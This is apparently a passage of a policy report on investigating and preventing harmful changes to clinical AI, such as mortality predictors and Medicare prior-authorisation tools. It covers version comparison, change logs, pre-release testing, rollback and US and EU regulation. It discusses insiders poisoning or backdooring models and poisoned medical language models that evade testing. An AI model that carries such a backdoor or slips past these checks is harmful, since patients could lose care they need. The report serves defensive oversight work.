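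Thirlwall also wants digital devices to restrict and record access to insulin stores, and cameras to film the stores until access requires biometric identification. These records would help innocent staff as well as investigators, because they could show that a suspected nurse never opened the fridge.

Cooper apologised to the families on the day of publication. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Government to act on Thirlwall patient safety recommendations* (2026) lists measures already under way, including plans for cameras over cots, new guidance on insulin, stronger guidance for medical examiners who review newborn deaths, and a scheme to bar senior managers who fail in their responsibilities. The department promised to respond in full after considering the whole report.

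### When deaths rise after a software update

Suppose more of the flagged patients die after a hospital updates a model that predicts death. The rise could have several innocent explanations, even though the update is an obvious suspect because everyone knows when it arrived. If the update came in December, winter infections may have brought in sicker patients. Coding may also have changed. If staff start recording mild pneumonia as bronchitis, the remaining pneumonia patients will be sicker on average, and the pneumonia death rate will rise without any extra deaths.

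The software may also contain an unintentional error. A normal result for creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is about 1 in the units most American laboratories use and about 88 in the units common in Europe. If a laboratory switched from American to European units and nobody adjusted the model, a normal result could be treated as severe kidney failure and raise the patient's predicted risk of death. A saboteur could cause the same error, but a mistake is far more likely.

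Suppose that of every 100,000 updates, 1,000 are followed by a rise in deaths because of sicker patients, changed coding or chance. Another 500 contain an honest error that causes a rise, and one contains sabotage. These numbers are invented, but sabotage is surely the rarest of the three. A hospital that sees a rise has a 1 in 1,501 chance of having found sabotage. If it proves the software is at fault, the chance is still only 1 in 501.

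The hospital should protect patients before it has that proof. It can usually return to the previous version of the software while it investigates, much as Thirlwall wants managers to move a suspected nurse. Restoring old software damages nobody's reputation, so the hospital can do it on weaker evidence than it would need to move a nurse. Doing so carries some risk, because the update may have fixed another dangerous fault. The hospital also needs to keep an exact copy of the suspect version, or it will destroy its best evidence.

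### Running the model again on the same patients

Investigators can compare two versions of a model by running both on the same patients' data, which is impossible with nurses because one of de Berk's shifts cannot be repeated with someone else on duty.

Suppose the old version recommended comfort care for 12% of patients in the autumn, and the new version recommended it for 20% in the winter. Investigators run the old version on the winter patients, and it recommends comfort care for 18% of them. Six of the eight extra percentage points therefore come from the change in patients and two from the update. The update adds a net 20 recommendations per 1,000 winter patients. Investigators can also list every patient on whom the two versions disagree, and doctors can review those charts without knowing which version gave which advice.

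They should run both versions on every patient, not just those who died, because choosing cases by outcome after suspicion had arisen was part of what went wrong in The Hague. Using real patients' records could also reveal a backdoor, since some of those records should contain the feature that activates it, while an ordinary test set may not.

The comparison works only if the hospital has kept the data each version received, along with the alert threshold and any written instructions. A language model's answers often vary at random, so investigators would have to run each case many times and compare how often each answer appears. If the fault is in the incoming data, as with the creatinine units, both versions may give the same bad advice, so investigators would have to check the inputs against the laboratory's original results.

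Even a perfect comparison shows only how the advice changed. Some doctors will have ignored the advice, and some patients would have died anyway. Reviewers still have to find out what each doctor saw and why treatment stopped before they can estimate how many deaths the update caused.

### From a faulty update to a person

Two engineers could lower the same alert threshold from 45 to 30 for very different reasons. One does it because the hospital wants to reach more patients who have never discussed their wishes, and records that reason and asks a committee to approve the change. The other makes the change at night with a colleague's login and deletes the log entry. Rerunning the model would give identical results in both cases.

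Investigators therefore need change logs that record who altered what, when, and with whose approval. Logs identify an account, but someone else may have used it, as allegedly happened with doctors' logins at Novus. Door records, messages and interviews can help show who made the change. Evidence of intent might include a payment, a threat, an attempt to avoid review or a false explanation given to colleagues. At Practice Fusion, emails and a contract revealed the purpose of the opioid alert, which doctors could not see from the menu on their screens.

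Logs can also mislead in the way shift charts do. If one engineer makes 60% of all changes to a hospital's models, she will probably be responsible for about 60% of the harmful mistakes. The chance that five unrelated faults would all be hers is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, which is far too high to suggest guilt. Investigators who already suspect her may then search her changes more closely than anyone else's and find more faults only because they looked harder. They could avoid this by mixing her changes with her colleagues' and asking outside reviewers to judge them without knowing who made each one.

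A nurse who suspected that someone had tampered with a risk score might not know who had changed it, or whether that person worked for the hospital or the vendor. Thirlwall's proposed protocol covers suspicions about health-care professionals, so it would not clearly apply.

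## Controls and laws on changing a clinical AI

A hospital would rather stop a harmful change before release than investigate deaths afterwards. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will die within six months. An analyst asks to retrain it on last year's records and lower its alert threshold, so that clinicians talk to more patients about their wishes for care. An honest analyst might well ask for this, but so might someone who wanted doctors to end treatment for more patients.

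### Checks before the update goes live

The first control is to require a second person's approval for any change to a model, so that an insider has to persuade or deceive a colleague. There is little evidence on how well this works for clinical AI, and second signatures have a poor record elsewhere. Shipman's colleagues kept countersigning his cremation forms, and physicians at both Practice Fusion and Purdue reportedly approved the opioid alert. Hospitals often have two nurses check a high-risk drug, but research has not clearly shown that this reduces errors. The second person probably needs to do some independent work, such as rerunning the tests, because someone who only signs will tend to trust the first person.

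Goh and colleagues propose that developers record the source of all training data and how they filtered it. For a model trained on hospital notes, that includes which records systems the notes came from and what period they cover. The hospital's security team would verify this before release. Such records could expose a batch of examples that nobody can account for. They would help less against a clerk who enters false information during ordinary work, because they would correctly trace it to the hospital's own system. Goh and colleagues present no test of their proposal.

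Next, the hospital should test the new version on cases its developers have never had access to, since developers can train a model, deliberately or not, to pass a test they have seen. Independent testing is good at finding ordinary weaknesses. Stanford's test of Epic's index found it less accurate for cancer patients than Epic had reported, although the patients' advanced disease may explain part of the gap. Independent testing is less reliable at detecting sabotage, since poisoned language models did about as well as clean ones on medical exams.

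A general test may include hardly any decisions about stopping treatment, so the hospital needs a separate set of end-of-life cases. Staff would run the old and new versions on the same cases, and clinicians from another hospital would review those where the advice differs. The set has to be large. If a change affects a share *f* of patients and the hospital tests *n* cases chosen at random, then:

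chance of including at least one affected case = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A test on 200 cases has an 87% chance of including at least one affected case if the change affects one patient in 100, but only an 18% chance if it affects one in 1,000. Raising that 18% to 95% would take about 3,000 cases. If the two versions disagreed on 4% of them, clinicians would have 120 charts to read. At 43 minutes each, the time Elmer's experts needed for a cardiac-arrest case, that would take 86 hours. A hospital could do this for a major update but not for every small one. No known published study has tried such a test on end-of-life advice.

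Before release, someone other than the analyst should store an exact copy of the new version, its threshold and any written instructions in a log that the analyst cannot edit. Someone should also read the log, because records alone don't prevent harm. At Somerset Medical Center, drug cabinets recorded the nurse Charles Cullen's requests for months before anyone understood the pattern.

### Release, rollback and whistleblowing

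The hospital could then give the new version to a few wards and compare their results with the other wards'. The best evidence for releasing software in stages is an accident in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but by then some 8.5 million machines had crashed, including many in hospitals. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages.

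The accident also shows the limits of rolling back to a previous version. Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Rolling back a mortality model would correct new predictions at once, but it would not cancel the do-not-resuscitate orders clinicians had already written. Staff would have to find those patients and ask them again what they wanted.

If all of this fails, a colleague may still notice something wrong and report it. Nurses at Gosport and at St. Luke's did, and the deaths continued, so protecting the person who reports is not enough unless someone has a duty to act. Financial rewards have worked in some fraud cases. The US False Claims Act forbids employers to punish staff who expose false billing of the government, and gives those who sue a share of the money recovered. A former vice-president of Modernizing Medicine brought the case that led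 to the company's $45 million kickback settlement. But the Act depends on false claims for public money, which a malicious change to a risk score might not involve.

### US rules on devices and decision support

No American law requires all these checks for every clinical AI. The strictest rules come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's agreement before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 the law has also allowed manufacturers to submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what harm the changes might do. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

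A plan might allow a vendor to retrain a model every year as long as its accuracy stays above a set level. Changing the model's purpose would still require a new review. However, the vendor runs the tests, and a corrupted model could meet the accuracy target. Abtahi and colleagues point out that regulators rarely require developers to test whether a medical model can withstand deliberate attack.

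Much hospital software is exempt from medical device rules. In 2016 Congress exempted decision-support software that advises professionals, does not analyse medical images or signals, and lets them independently review the basis for its advice. An unexplained risk score arguably fails the last condition, but the FDA relaxed its reading of the exemption in January 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes that many decision-support tools inside patients' records fall outside FDA review.

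The main federal safeguard for those tools has been a transparency rule that ends on December 28, 2026. Since January 2025, vendors of certified records software have had to show users 31 facts about each predictive tool, including who built it, who paid for it, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. They have also had to manage each tool's risks. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the software, finalised the repeal of both duties on October 26, 2026.

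The repeal was part of a wider deregulation. ONC first proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification requirements, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). It ultimately dropped 14, which Landi (2026) called a significant retreat in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, but it still repealed the AI disclosure requirements. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that removing unnecessary requirements will give vendors more time to meet hospitals' needs and make it easier for new companies to compete.

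ONC also said that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures. That is probably true, but as Nonalgorithmic points out in reply, the main readers were the hospital committees that choose software and check its safety. Those committees could compare what a vendor had promised with what the tool did. They can still demand the same 31 facts in a contract and at each update, although a small rural hospital has less bargaining power than a large chain. However, a vendor that was hiding a sponsor, as Practice Fusion did, could have lied in the disclosures about who paid.

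A federal nondiscrimination rule still requires hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the decision tools they use, for instance on grounds of race, age or disability. The rule would apply to a model that steered disabled patients towards comfort care, but probably not to one that did so equally for all very sick patients.

### US rules on coverage decisions

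Since 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base each decision about medical necessity on the patient's own circumstances, including medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need in a nursing facility but may not end coverage on that prediction alone.

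California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has similar aims for state-regulated health plans. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or reduce care as not medically necessary. An AI tool must consider the individual patient instead of relying only on group data, and regulators can inspect it. Arizona and Texas have also restricted the use of AI to refuse care. These state laws are unlikely to help people in Medicare Advantage, because federal Medicare law overrides most state rules about those plans, as it did with most of the claims in the Lokken case.

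### WISeR: paying vendors for refusals

The WISeR pilot tests whether rules can restrain a company that earns money by refusing care. A doctor in one of the six states can ask for approval before a procedure, or perform it and submit the bill for the company to review before Medicare pays. WISeR companies receive a share of the spending they avert, whereas Medicare's usual contractors are paid what their reviews cost, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by GAO, the US government's audit office.

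CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* explains how CMS calculates the company's payment for each refused request. CMS starts with the average that Medicare spends on that service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the quality of the company's work. The company gets only one payment per patient for each service, and none if a resubmitted request or an appeal succeeds. Besides the clinician's check, CMS audits the decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company for poor performance.

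The quality adjustment is a weak deterrent. EFF found in the programme's records that low scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. If a company earns $100 for each of 1,000 refusals that stand, a 10% penalty cuts its income from $100,000 to $90,000. It could recover the loss with about 111 more refusals that stand, at $90 each. The threat of losing all payment, or the contract, is more likely to influence a company's behaviour.

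Appeals are also less of a safeguard than they seem. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that a provider can appeal only after performing the procedure and submitting a claim. If the patient forgoes the procedure after a refusal, there is no claim to appeal and the company keeps its money. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, but that takes staff time. DLA Piper adds that Medicare once paid auditors contingency fees, and the denials that followed created a large backlog of appeals.

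CMS defends the pilot as a way to cut fraud and waste without changing what Medicare covers. Medicare's advisers estimated that the program spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with minimal benefit (Knowles, 2026, *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*). Doctors do overuse some of the procedures in the pilot, which include steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

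CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies about problems in the first months, Hanson reported. According to the warnings, 459 patients in New Jersey were waiting for decision letters by February 6, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. CMS also used the warnings to question one company's pattern of denials in Washington state. Two of the companies replied that the problems came from a rushed start and were largely fixed. The warnings do not show whether any patient lost necessary care, but in records that EFF obtained, doctors described patients crying in pain as they waited, and one request went unanswered for 83 days.

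EFF's records also show a failure of control before release. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company handling Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept the launch date, so Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready, which was safer for patients than relying on unfinished software.

The best evidence on human review comes from Texas, where the AI approved 62% of requests and clinicians' reviews raised the figure to 84%, according to press reports that Nonalgorithmic cites. Clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). This suggests that they were not simply accepting the software's output, even though they worked for a company that profits from refusals. It doesn't show that the AI was wrong about those requests, because the software may have referred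 every case it could not settle to them. It also doesn't show whether the remaining refusals were right. Jeff Marr, a health economist quoted by Knowles, called the models "a complete black box".

A wrong refusal in this pilot is more likely to prolong pain than to cause a death. That could change if the programme grows. A planning document from June 2025, also among EFF's records, listed air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions.

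Congress may end the pilot first. In June 2026 a House committee approved a ban on funding the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary law that funds the government, including the pilot, expires on December 11, as Hanson noted.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only major law that deals with data poisoning by name. Makers of high-risk systems must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to corrupt training data or the ready-made models they build on. They must also manage risks throughout a system's life, check the quality of their data, keep automatic logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. A hospital that uses a high-risk system must assign competent staff to oversee it and generally keep its logs for at least six months.

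Medical software counts as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it, as it does for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. A separate list of high-risk systems includes emergency triage systems and software that public authorities use to decide who can receive health services.

None of these duties applies yet. In May 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the Act's original dates from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for medical devices. Until then, makers of medical software must follow the existing device rules, which require security measures but were not written to address corrupted training data.

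Once the duties apply, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system will take on its maker's obligations. That should cover a hospital that retrains a vendor's model. A hospital that builds a model only for its own patients may escape these obligations, because device law does not normally require an outside body to assess equipment a hospital makes for itself.

### Reporting AI errors

Since August 2026, hospitals and clinicians have been able to report AI-related risks to ECRI's network, as Taylor noted. One strange recommendation may look like a glitch, but ten similar reports from hospitals with the same software would justify an investigation. To reveal such a pattern, each report would need to include the model's version, its recommendation and what the clinician did.

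Voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported. A nurse may report a dangerous dose that the software suggested, but a doctor who believes a false prediction that a patient will die sees no error to report. The reporting network is too new for anyone to know whether it can detect deliberate manipulation.

US law requires hospitals to report deaths that a medical device may have caused, but this doesn't cover exempt decision support software, which isn't legally a device. Once the EU's reporting duties take effect, makers of high-risk AI will have to report serious incidents to the authorities, within ten days if someone has died.

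### Insiders the rules miss

Anyone who secretly altered software to kill patients would be committing a crime under ordinary homicide law. The gaps are in the rules that might prevent the change or reveal it:

| Insider and change | Rules that might apply | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital analyst retunes the hospital's own model | US nondiscrimination rule | Nobody outside the hospital has to approve the change |
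| A hospital manager sets a target for do-not-resuscitate orders | Laws on patient consent | No one has to disclose the target to patients |
| A vendor's employee alters exempt decision support | Kickback law, if a sponsor paid | No required test before release |
| A payer sets targets for how long patients stay | Medicare's individual-circumstances rule, SB 1120 | The rules govern the refusal, not the pressure on staff before it |

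The payer's case is the hardest to fix by regulating software. Medicare forbids Medicare Advantage insurers from paying physicians to limit a particular patient's necessary care. But naviHealth's care coordinators were nurses and therapists, and the alleged target covered their average results rather than individual patients. A rule requiring insurers to disclose bonuses and targets for anyone who influences coverage would address the problem more directly. It would also have alerted nursing-home residents to the bonuses UnitedHealth reportedly paid.

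Requiring hospitals that tune their own models to seek federal approval would discourage useful local work, such as adapting a score to patients not represented in the vendor's data. Requiring an outside reviewer only for changes to end-of-life models would be more proportionate.

### What tighter control would cost

Every check delays good changes as well as bad ones. If a laboratory changes its units and healthy kidneys start to look like they are failing, patients need a correction that day and can't wait for a three-month trial. Hospitals therefore need an emergency route, which an insider could also try to use. One compromise is to let two people restore an earlier, tested version immediately but require the full review for anything new.

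Privacy law can slow audits, particularly across several hospitals, as Abtahi and colleagues warned. In the US, a hospital can generally use its own records to check the quality of its care, so combining records from many hospitals is the greater obstacle. Hospitals could instead share counts, such as how many patients each version of the AI flagged and how many of those patients had treatment withdrawn. Counts for rare diseases might still identify someone, and counts would not let an auditor read the charts behind a suspicious number.

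Public suspicion could also harm dying patients. The Liverpool Care Pathway, a British plan for care in the last days of life, became notorious in 2012 after newspapers reported that hospitals received payments linked to its use and that some families had not known their relatives were on it. An independent review in 2013 found that the pathway helped people die with dignity when staff used it well, but that some staff had treated it as a checklist. The government withdrew it the following year. A careless accusation against a model that predicts death could similarly make doctors reluctant to discuss dying, and leave patients with aggressive treatment they would have refused. Hospitals can reduce that risk by telling patients when a prediction prompted the conversation, who benefits financially from their choice, and that they can keep full treatment.
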